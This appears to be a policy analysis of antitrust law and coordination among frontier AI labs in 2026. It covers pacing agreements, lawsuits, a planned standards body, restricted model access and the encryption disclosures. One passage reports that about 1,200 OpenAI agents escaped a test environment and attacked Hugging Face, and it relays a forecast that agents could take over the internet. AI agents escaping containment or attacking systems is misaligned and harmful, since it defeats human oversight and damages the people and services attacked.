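Two labs that exchange attack signatures can still release their next models whenever they like, so if both had planned to release in March, customers get two safer models in March. If the labs agree to wait until June, customers wait three more months for either model, and neither lab risks losing them to the other in the meantime. The labs may use the time to make their models safer, but they benefit from the break in competition even if they don't.

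Holland & Knight lists three things labs could agree to limit: the computing power they use for training, the kind of training they do, and their use of AI systems to improve AI systems. Labs could also agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that can break into software at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer could release it or train it further. All of these limit what the labs produce, and courts normally apply the per se rule when competitors agree to restrict output for its own sake. Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court classifies this way. Labs would face much less legal risk if they funded safety research jointly and each chose its own timetable.

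Not every coordinated pause requires labs to make promises to each other. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, describe four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when a model shows dangerous capabilities:

1. Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
2. Developers agree to pause under certain conditions.
3. A single auditor tests the models of several developers, who have agreed to pause if any model fails.
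4. The law requires developers to run the tests and pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

Only the collective promise and the shared auditor involve an agreement between competitors, so only they would need protection from Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

### The collective-action argument

Supporters of pacing say that labs face a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off slowing down but each loses by slowing down alone. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) makes this argument about frontier labs and adds that the mere possibility of an antitrust case may deter them from cooperating.

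A hypothetical market with two labs shows how the problem arises. Each lab can pace its development or race. If both make the same choice, each earns $10 billion. If only one races, it earns $16 billion and the other earns $4 billion. A serious accident would cost each lab $20 billion. Its probability is 5% if both pace, 15% if one races and 25% if both race. The table shows each lab's expected earnings minus the expected cost of an accident, in billions of dollars.

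| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A paces** | A gets 9, B gets 9 | A gets 1, B gets 13 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 13, B gets 1 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

Lab A gets $4 billion more by racing than by pacing, whatever Lab B does, and the same is true for Lab B. Both therefore race and get $5 billion each, although they would get $9 billion each if both paced.

The result depends on how much of an accident's cost the labs bear. Racing earns a lab an extra $6 billion and makes an accident 10 percentage points more likely. If an accident cost each lab more than $60 billion, either lab would slow down without an agreement. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, seems to think labs are close to this position. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that labs have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers will not buy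 a dangerous product. He is probably right about faults that customers notice. But a lab may lose few customers over an accident that mostly harms other people, and a court cannot make a lab pay more than it has.

The labs' gains are also a poor guide to whether an agreement would help the public. Suppose an accident would cost everyone else $200 billion. If both labs slow down, the expected damage to the public falls from $50 billion to $10 billion. The public benefits only if waiting for better models costs customers less than $40 billion, but the labs would want the agreement either way.

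The benefit also depends on how labs use the time. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two of safety research now could greatly reduce the risk. Two developments changed his mind. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and which he says has accelerated progress since the summer. The other is an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), an opinion article in Il Foglio, objects that he does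 not explain how he arrived at this forecast. The incident is good evidence that labs can lose control of their agents, but it does not show how soon such a loss could become a catastrophe.

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that coordination is as hard as people assume. She asks why four of the people who are racing while warning of danger, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, could not just talk to each other. One reason is antitrust law. If four competitors privately agreed to slow down, their conversation could become the main evidence in a case against them.

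### Enforcement, absent rivals and private control

Even if labs could lawfully agree on a pace, each would be tempted to cheat. In the table, a lab that secretly races while the other keeps to the agreed pace gets $13 billion instead of $9 billion. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, compares the problem with arms control. The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect from a distance, but allowed underground tests, which they couldn't detect that way. From outside, a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same as one where a model is answering users' questions.

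Amodei proposes putting outside evaluators inside each lab, with access similar to an employee's. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. These evaluators could see much that satellite images don't show, but only if the lab cooperates. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Without an exemption, labs also could not count on courts to enforce a pacing agreement, because courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts. An exemption could therefore make the agreement more binding as well as protect the labs from lawsuits.

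A pacing agreement would also do less good if capable rivals did not join. Zuckerberg did not endorse Amodei's proposal, and no American agreement would bind Chinese labs. Leading open models were an estimated four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, so if their Chinese developers kept the same speed, a six-month pause by American labs would erase most or all of the American lead. The loss would be smaller if Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to copy.

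The New Indian Express also describes an academic model of a two-player race in which the leader pauses and the other player speeds up to take advantage. The model suggests that the weaker player stops doing this when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it gets fewer chips. The article therefore criticises Amodei for paying more attention to chip controls than to sharing evidence of danger with Beijing. Chinese state media object to China being left out. China Daily, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, called the proposal a "club" that had drafted its rules before announcing the guest list.

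Other critics object to letting the companies set the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Il Foglio argues that the plan would raise rivals' costs, because Anthropic wants governments to require other labs to accept the evaluators it has accepted voluntarily. Its opinion article *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) treats admitting evaluators as a credible sign that Anthropic means what it says, because the company has to spend money and give up some confidentiality to do so. Demanding common limits puts Anthropic at less of a disadvantage, the article argues, because those limits also restrain its competitors.

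Whether a pacing agreement protects the leader depends on the kind of limit it sets. Suppose the leading lab scores 100 on some measure of capability and a rival scores 80. If nobody may develop a model above 100 until it passes certain tests, the leader has to stop and the rival can catch up. If nobody may improve by more than 10 points a year, and both labs improve by the full 10, the rival is still 20 points behind a year later. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Keeping that advantage would make it easier for them to agree, but it also gives their competitors reason to fear the agreement.

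### Amodei's request and the other labs' responses

Amodei's first essay, published on 12 September, proposed three steps: evaluators inside each lab, coordination between labs in democratic countries, and coordination with other governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. On the second, Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he said the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

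A waiver for conversations might let labs discuss how fast they should move, but it would not necessarily let them agree on a limit. Some requests seem to have gone further. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. In 2024, according to Felstead, Anthropic asked regulators only for guidance on what safety coordination existing law permits.

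Altman, Musk and Hassabis all responded favourably on the day the essay was published. Altman agreed on the need to pace development and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan (Outlook India, *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*).

OpenAI also disagreed with Amodei about the law. Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said labs did not need to "wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting work. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. Both positions are reasonable when applied to evaluators and shared safety research. But an exemption would matter most for an agreement to limit the pace of development,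 and neither man explained how labs could lawfully make one.

Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules behind an antitrust waiver. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told the labs to stop pretending they needed to suspend antitrust law so they could "form a cartel", as quoted in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

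Senators had considered an exemption before Amodei's essay. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that earlier in the year they had secured a narrow one for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill. Her headline describes an attempt, and companies were still asking for an exemption in October, so the provision had probably dropped out by then. No such exemption appears to have become law, but the Senate had yet to debate the bill in early November, so lawmakers may have had another chance to add one.

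### Replies from officials and competition experts

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, responded on 15 September, saying in a personal capacity that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Regulation could keep newcomers out, and the exemption would let the established companies stop competing with each other. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that he also called the combination "moat-digging". His argument is stronger against a broad exemption combined with expensive rules than against a waiver that only lets engineers compare safety tests.

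Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more encouraging. He thought existing law gave labs enough room to coordinate on safety, and he offered to meet with any lab that had a concern. According to Mondaq, the department was reportedly considering updated guidance.

Two former Biden administration officials also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said that existing law already covers dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division, said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products, and that the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Kanter's first point conflicts with the collective-action argument, since a lab may be able to build a safe product alone but lose too many customers by taking the time.

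These officials disagree with Amodei less than it may seem. Sharing information about attacks and jailbreaks is usually lawful already, so labs probably do not need a waiver for that. But none of the four officials said labs could lawfully agree to develop models more slowly.

Other specialists disagree about whether the labs could lawfully agree on pace. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Antitrust Division, argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. He would defend them under the ancillary restraints doctrine, which allows a restriction that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thought the labs had weakened their position by talking about slowing down, and that they should have emphasised joint work on safety procedures, with slower releases as a side effect. A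 court would still look at what the labs agreed to do, but they could defend a month of joint testing more easily than a month's delay without any joint work.

A safety agreement can also let companies avoid competing on safety. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars because they had worked together on cleaner exhaust systems and then agreed not to do better than the law required. If labs agreed that 30 days of testing was enough, a customer who wanted a model tested for 90 days might not find one. An agreement that sets a minimum and lets each lab do more would avoid this problem.

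In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption, and that the most common answer was to reject one but welcome guidance. Several suggested business review letters. One wanted regulation that applies before companies release their models, arguing that major developers had shown their incentives did not lead them to prevent the risks. Another thought a standards body could address safety concerns under existing law.

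One contributor challenged the idea that existing law could handle such an agreement by weighing its safety benefits against the harm to competition. The Supreme Court arguably ruled out such weighing in the 1978 engineers' case. The contributor feared that allowing it would encourage companies to offer other excuses unrelated to competition. The contributor also preferred guidance to an exemption, because agencies can change or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a statute.

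The Chamber selected the panel, so the answers do not measure opinion among antitrust experts generally. Panelists had to choose between saying that no exemption was needed and saying that "an exemption or guidance" was needed, which left no clear option for those who wanted only guidance. The panel's resistance to an exemption is still notable because the Chamber says it chose people from across the political spectrum.

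### The class action against four labs

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a lawsuit in a federal court in northern California, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow their work. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers to these services across the United States.

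The plaintiffs say the coordination largely took place on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposals. They allege it began to form earlier, and point to a July statement signed by senior employees of several labs. The statement acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the American government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

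The plaintiffs allege that subscribers will get less value for their money because the models will improve more slowly. They object to competitors replacing each lab's own choice of pace with "collective restraint", but not to a lab slowing down by itself.

The public evidence of an agreement is weak. A complaint has to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and publicly supporting an essay is not a promise to do what it proposes. The reported statements contain no common release date, limit on computing power or penalty for not complying. Amodei wrote that some of the coordination would require government support, which suggests that he did not think the labs had already agreed to it. The July statement was a request for government action, and the law generally protects joint lobbying even when competitors would benefit from the result.

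Lehane's statement may help the plaintiffs more. He confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs could ask for records of those discussions. Messages in which the labs promised to delay their next models could greatly strengthen their case, though messages about test methods would not help them much.

The plaintiffs would also have to connect any slowdown to the alleged agreement. OpenAI paused some training after the July incident, before Amodei published his essay, so it had an obvious reason to pause apart from any agreement. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and more models in November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. These releases make it harder to show that subscribers have already lost something, but they do not prove that Anthropic avoided slowing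 down, since better models might have arrived sooner without the alleged agreement.

A small loss per subscriber could add up to a large total. If 10 million subscribers each paid $240 a year and the slowdown made their subscriptions worth 5% less, they would lose $120 million a year, which antitrust law would triple to $360 million. Measuring the loss would be difficult because the plaintiffs would need evidence of how good the models would have been without the slowdown, which even the labs may not know.

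The companies did not immediately comment on the lawsuit. No court appears to have ruled on whether the case can proceed or whether the four plaintiffs can represent other subscribers, so the agreement is still only alleged.

### Amodei's second essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, Amodei still considered a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first (Amodei, 2026). He proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier development. The White House Accord had already recommended measures similar to embedded evaluators in September.

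The speed limit would make a lab wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Legislation would avoid much of the antitrust problem. If Congress required every frontier lab to wait 60 days, each lab could obey without promising its competitors anything. The law would also bind labs that refused to cooperate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes Amodei's first essay, which called regulation the most effective method of pacing for this reason. Anthropic's voluntary measures also avoid the antitrust problem, because the company adopted them alone.

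Those measures are hard to check from outside, however. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see when training starts. The 14-day rule exempts safety, security and alignment work, and Anthropic decides what counts. The company had also already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share-offering documents. Tech Trenches still believes Anthropic delayed something, because lying in those documents would carry legal risk.

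A law could also exclude competitors if Congress sets its threshold too low. Sacks claimed that Anthropic's lobbyists wanted the rules to cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*. Frontier models use around 10²⁷, 100 times as many. Sacks argued that even a start-up adapting an open model of that size could then face all the rules. This is an opponent's account of private lobbying, but the objection would apply to any bill with such a threshold. Congress could reduce the problem by exempting small firms or basing the rules on what a model can do.

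In passages quoted by thezvi, Amodei argues that obeying AI legislation should not by itself shield a company from liability, and that states should generally be free to pass stricter rules. Both positions weaken the charge that he wants regulation only for Anthropic's benefit, since they would expose Anthropic to more lawsuits and rules.

### Three proposals for labs that want to cooperate

Until Congress passes such a law, labs that want to cooperate have to rely on existing rules or persuade lawmakers to change them. Felstead's proposal offers them the broadest protection. He suggests safe harbours modelled on existing laws for information sharing and joint research, along with guidance from the antitrust agencies. He wants to encourage cooperation such as testing each other's models, reporting incidents to each other, sharing computing power for safety work, setting standards, and agreeing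 to pause development if a model breaches a safety threshold. In June, after Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated and verified pause, Felstead (2026) examined whether antitrust law might prevent it.

A safe harbour for testing would be fairly hard to abuse if labs could share only test results and had to keep them from sales staff. A safe harbour for pauses would need stricter conditions, because labs could set the danger threshold at whatever level their next models were about to reach, then use the pause to sell their existing models for longer. Sharing computing power could also reveal how much each lab has and what it plans to train.

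In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposes protection for labs that cooperate on safety and on preventing theft and distillation, provided that they publish the weights of capable models on a regular schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The institute hopes that regular American releases would draw developers away from Chinese models, which accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models. Many companies can run the same open model, so they compete on price.

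This exchange would give the public something even if the labs used their protection selfishly. But a lab could meet its obligation by publishing a model so weak that nobody wanted it, or delay publication by failing its own model in the risk evaluation. Labs could also use their protection against distillation to exclude cheaper competitors. If the evaluators approved a dangerous model, the lab could not take back the published weights. The institute accepts that only a narrow range of models would be both safe enough to publish and good enough to compete with Chinese ones.

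In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026) would give labs no new antitrust protection. They call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime. Labs could then discuss safety under existing law, and customers could still sue if the talks turned into a cartel. Mondaq recommends precautions that suit this approach: labs should define the project narrowly, limit the sensitive information they exchange and keep making their own decisions. The main danger is that talks about how long a safety test takes can easily turn into talks about when each lab will release its next model. Labs that take the law seriously may also avoid useful conversations for fear of a lawsuit.

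| What labs want to do | Felstead's safe harbours | The Manhattan Institute's exchange | Hanley and Rao's talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report safety incidents to each other | Protected | Protected if they publish models on schedule | Lawful only where existing law allows it |
| Jointly refuse to serve a company they accuse of distillation | Not on his list of cooperation | Possibly protected, depending on the wording | No new protection |
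| Agree to wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next | Possibly protected if a safety threshold triggers the wait | Not clearly protected | No new protection |

For incident reports, any of these reforms would mostly add certainty. An exemption would matter most for a common waiting period, which is also where labs could most easily profit from abusing it. Congress could limit the abuse by protecting only pauses that use a shared auditor, a public threshold and an end date. The auditor would then control the timing, so labs could no longer schedule a pause to suit their sales. But a lab that could choose or replace the auditor might still influence when its competitors had to stop.

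## Who chooses the members and sets the terms

Whoever picks the auditor for a shared pause has some control over every lab that takes part. The same is true of whoever picks the members of a restricted access programme, or decides which companies to warn about a newly found weakness. Someone has to make five decisions:

1. whether a model or discovery is too dangerous for general release;
2. who gets access to it;
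3. what they may do with it;
4. what to tell the public;
5. when to end the restriction.

A party well placed to make one of these decisions may be a poor choice to make another. Anthropic's engineers can measure how often a model breaks into a test network, but they can't determine from that whether a Portuguese hospital should get the model before a bank in Ohio.

| Decision | Who made it in 2026 | Published criteria | Recourse for those who disagree |
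|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to withhold | Anthropic for Mythos Preview; the US government for Anthropic's newest models in June | Anthropic wants strong enough safeguards first, by its own judgement | Buy a rival's model, if there is one |
| Who gets access | Anthropic, and since October the US government too for the highest tier | The harm an attack on the applicant could do; security requirements | Apply again or try another lab |
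| Permitted uses | Anthropic | A list of allowed work for each tier | Apply for a higher tier |
| What to tell the public | Anthropic for software flaws; OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government for weaknesses in encryption | Disclosure deadlines for software flaws; none stated for encryption | Find and publish the same weakness independently |
| When to end the restriction | Anthropic for Mythos Preview; the US government for the June suspension | Better safeguards, with no date | Wait |

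Anthropic's rules are most detailed on what members may do and vaguest on when a restriction ends. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes the company's promise to wait for "highly robust safeguards", but outsiders can't tell from that promise when the safeguards are robust enough. Refused applicants also have little recourse, because no independent body appears to hear appeals and, after the *Northwest* case, antitrust law does not require one.

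### How Anthropic chose Glasswing's members

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it judged organisations by how much harm an attack on them could do and how well they could protect the model. It said a successful attack on any partner's code "could be catastrophic". However, its own estimate of 100 million people at risk applied only to most partners, so some presumably fell below that figure.

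The number of people at risk is a reasonable first test, but it does not measure how much good access would do. Suppose a software company serves 120 million people and has an excellent security team. Access to the model cuts its yearly chance of a major attack from 2% to 1.5%, which spares 600,000 people on average. A smaller company serves 15 million people and has weaker defences. If access cuts its chance from 10% to 4%, that spares 900,000 people, so the smaller company should come first even though it serves far fewer than 100 million. But if it has too few programmers to fix what the model finds, and its chance falls only to 8%, access spares 300,000 people and the larger company should come first. Anthropic would need to know how quickly applicants can repair their software as well as how many people use it.

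The test also depends on whom Anthropic counts. An open-source library maintained by three volunteers may have no customers but still be part of products that a billion people use. Most maintainers have dealt with Glasswing as recipients of its reports. When some of them asked Anthropic to slow down, they were in effect asking for a say in the programme's terms. Since October they have at least been able to apply for the lowest tier of access, as small firms can.

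JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners. Anthropic did not name the organisations that joined in June, so a bank in Frankfurt or Mumbai cannot tell whether its competitors have access. This makes it hard for the bank to argue that Anthropic has treated it unfairly. Singh had questioned the selection in April.

Governments had no guaranteed place either, and CISA was still without the model two weeks after the launch.

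The US government could have had a larger role earlier. Engadget reports that in May President Trump was expected to sign an executive order letting the government share AI-discovered flaws with critical institutions before the models that found them became public, which would have given officials a say in who received early warnings. The signing was reportedly called off at the last minute because Trump and the technology industry objected. Since October the government has had a formal role in selection through the joint review for Specialized Access, the tier that Glasswing's members now hold. A company that wants to join them now has to satisfy both the government and a lab.

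### The June suspension

In June the US government issued an export control order that overruled Anthropic's judgement of what was safe to release and led the company to withdraw Fable 5 and its other models of that class worldwide.

An export order can affect customers inside the United States because American export rules often treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's country. A company that sells a model over the internet usually does not know its users' nationalities, so withdrawing the model worldwide may have been the quickest way for Anthropic to comply, though it may have had other reasons for doing so.

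The government usually imposes such controls on commercial technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Commerce Department administers. The department can send a single company a letter requiring it to get a licence, as it did in 2022 for Nvidia's most advanced AI chips. The Act exempts most of these decisions from the law that ordinarily lets companies challenge federal agencies in court. If the June order rested on this Act, Anthropic would have had little chance of a quick appeal, and its customers even less.

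The suspension had ended by late August, when Fable 5 was publicly available again. While it lasted, Cisco and some other early testers kept the older Mythos Preview, but ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost it. An export rule can easily produce this result because it distinguishes Americans from foreigners regardless of whether they are defenders or attackers. ENISA has no vote in American elections and no contract that could override an American order, so European governments that rely on a restricted American model for defence have to plan for losing it.

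### The planned standards body

Labs may soon set some of these terms through an organisation of their own. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The companies approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, to be its chief executive, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, as a possible leader.

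SAFA would turn the three companies' public safety promises into practical benchmarks and help developers test advanced models before release. The companies were still considering whether SAFA should also assess models itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does this, but people in the industry told reporters that it lacks the expertise and money to examine the most complex models. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) suggests that SAFA could set checkpoints that developers must meet as their models become more powerful. SAFA would then influence when every participating lab could release a model and start to resemble a pacing agreement.

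The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made the comparison in July, when he proposed a standards body with US government backing. He expected industry to provide most of the funding, according to The Straits Times. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the labs had first wanted federal oversight. By late September, they intended to go ahead without it, The Information reported.

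That change removes much of what makes FINRA accountable. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve most of its rules. A firm that FINRA punishes or refuses to admit can appeal to the commission and then to a court. Without an equivalent of the commission, a developer that failed SAFA's tests could appeal only to SAFA, whose main funders might be the developer's competitors.

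A standards body funded by industry is not necessarily biased, and the public does not have to pay for it. But a lab could threaten to leave whenever it disliked a result. If three labs paid equal shares, SAFA would lose a third of its budget when one left. The threat would be weaker if labs committed to several years of payments that did not depend on test results. SAFA could also give seats to smaller developers, customers and independent scientists. This would partly answer Cohere's Aidan Gomez, who objects to a few companies writing rules for everyone.

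Others objected to the idea itself. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted binding rules instead of voluntary industry standards. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination and argued that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. His position avoids a private regulator, but it leaves the decision to release a dangerous model entirely to the company that would sell it. As of early December, the three labs do not appear to have launched SAFA.

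### The cryptography disclosures

In the first days of December, labs and a government jointly decided what everyone else could know. Much of the encryption that protects websites, bank transfers and private messages depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. RSA, for example, is secure only as long as factoring the product of two large prime numbers remains impractical. A future quantum computer could solve these problems, so engineers have developed "post-quantum" encryption based on different ones.

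According to a joint statement that OpenAI published on 5 December, researchers testing unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they have always existed, and a software update that keeps the same method cannot remove them. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the American post-quantum standards were unaffected.

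People learned about the weaknesses in stages.

| When | What happened | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
| "In recent months" | The two labs find the weaknesses and report them to the US government | Nothing |
| Some weeks before December | The National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly asks both labs to pause their research on encryption | Nothing |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes separate research on attacking post-quantum encryption | The method, which independent experts call impractical |
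| 2 December | Three US agencies say that AI companies have found something; eight technology companies urge faster upgrades | That some encryption in use is affected, but not which |
| 3 December | The US standards institute, NIST, comments | No names of algorithms and no technical details |
| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic issue their joint statement | Who found the weaknesses and that newer standards avoid them |

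The eight companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026). At least one of them knew more than the public. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote on 2 December that the company had been "briefed on something". A day before the government's warning, he had told Nolan (2026), in *‘This isn’t over’*, that such results would have to be "very carefully shared with critical parties". He added that Cloudflare often hears about flaws early because so much of the internet runs through its network. This test is similar to Glasswing's 100 million people and has the same weakness, because it can overlook a hospital that depends on encryption and is critical only to its patients.

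The labs and the government withheld the names of the affected algorithms, the methods, and the exact dates of the discoveries. The agencies' joint statement, which the NSA published, also gave no technical requirements or timetable for upgrades, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). Outsiders could still guess which algorithms were affected. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noticed that separate NSA guidance told operators of the most sensitive government systems to remove several encryption methods, including some widely used to secure websites. Reuters reported that Prince advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, another common method, could be vulnerable.

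Keeping the methods secret is easy to justify because attackers need them and defenders don't. Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to justify, because although the names would help attackers decide where to look, they would also help a company with 500 systems decide which to upgrade first. Timing also matters, because spies already record encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. If a clinic must keep patients' records secret for ten years and attackers will be able to break its encryption in six, any records it sends today will be readable for the last four of those years, and each month's delay in upgrading exposes another month of records. An early general warning would therefore help the clinic even without details.

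The companies' timetables are perhaps the best clue to how worried they are. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to upgrade their systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and Cloudflare moved its target from 2029 to 2027. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the American warning by advising organisations with valuable data or critical systems to finish their most urgent upgrades by 1 January 2031. The later British date may only reflect how slowly large organisations replace equipment. It could also mean that the agency knew less than the labs or judged the danger differently, and British organisations cannot tell which explanation is right.

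Partial disclosure also caused confusion. Rumours had already spread that an AI model had broken common encryption. Experts saw no evidence of this but still wanted businesses to upgrade quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the coordinated statements of 5 December as an attempt to avoid repeating the chaotic warnings of the days before. As investors reacted, Bitcoin fell by nearly 12% on 3 December and Cloudflare's shares rose by 15% (Landymore, 2026, *The CEO of Cloudflare Is “Vagueposting About the End of the Internet*). Cloudflare has offered post-quantum encryption since 2022, so a frightening warning was good for its business. This is a reason not to rely on a briefed company to tell the public how serious a danger is, even though the warning may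 be right.

Secrecy can also silence people who might correct such a company. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) says he understood that the experts who knew the details were sworn to secrecy. He adds that they risked losing access to the most significant event of their careers if they spoke. Whoever chooses which experts to brief therefore gains some control over who can criticise the decision to withhold.

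The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more than disclosure. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times report that the agency wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*, reports that the NSA had also been using AI for months to test encryption standards itself and was keeping the results secret. Neither the agency nor the companies confirmed or denied the request. The companies' joint statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, which reads like polite disagreement with the NSA. However, the companies also said they had restricted access to the findings.

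### Who has the best claim to decide

A lab can claim the authority to choose members and set terms because it knows its model best. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, nobody else could have tested the model as thoroughly. A lab can also act within hours. This speed matters because a lab that withholds a model can still release it later, but it can't undo what attackers learned from an early release.

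The main objection to letting a lab decide alone whether to withhold a model is that it has a commercial interest in the decision. Testing also shows the lab what the model can do, but not how quickly a water company can install a patch or how many volunteers maintain a software library. A lab's special knowledge doesn't last long either. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in encryption separately, and they acknowledge in their statement that other countries have research labs too. Outsiders therefore have good reason to let a lab withhold a model at first, but less reason to let it decide alone how long to keep withholding it.

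An elected government has a better claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, because voters can remove it. It can also compel a lab that refuses to cooperate. But voters cannot judge decisions that officials keep secret. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc". When Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, called on the labs to act responsibly over encryption, he cited their commitments under the voluntary White House Accord rather than any law.

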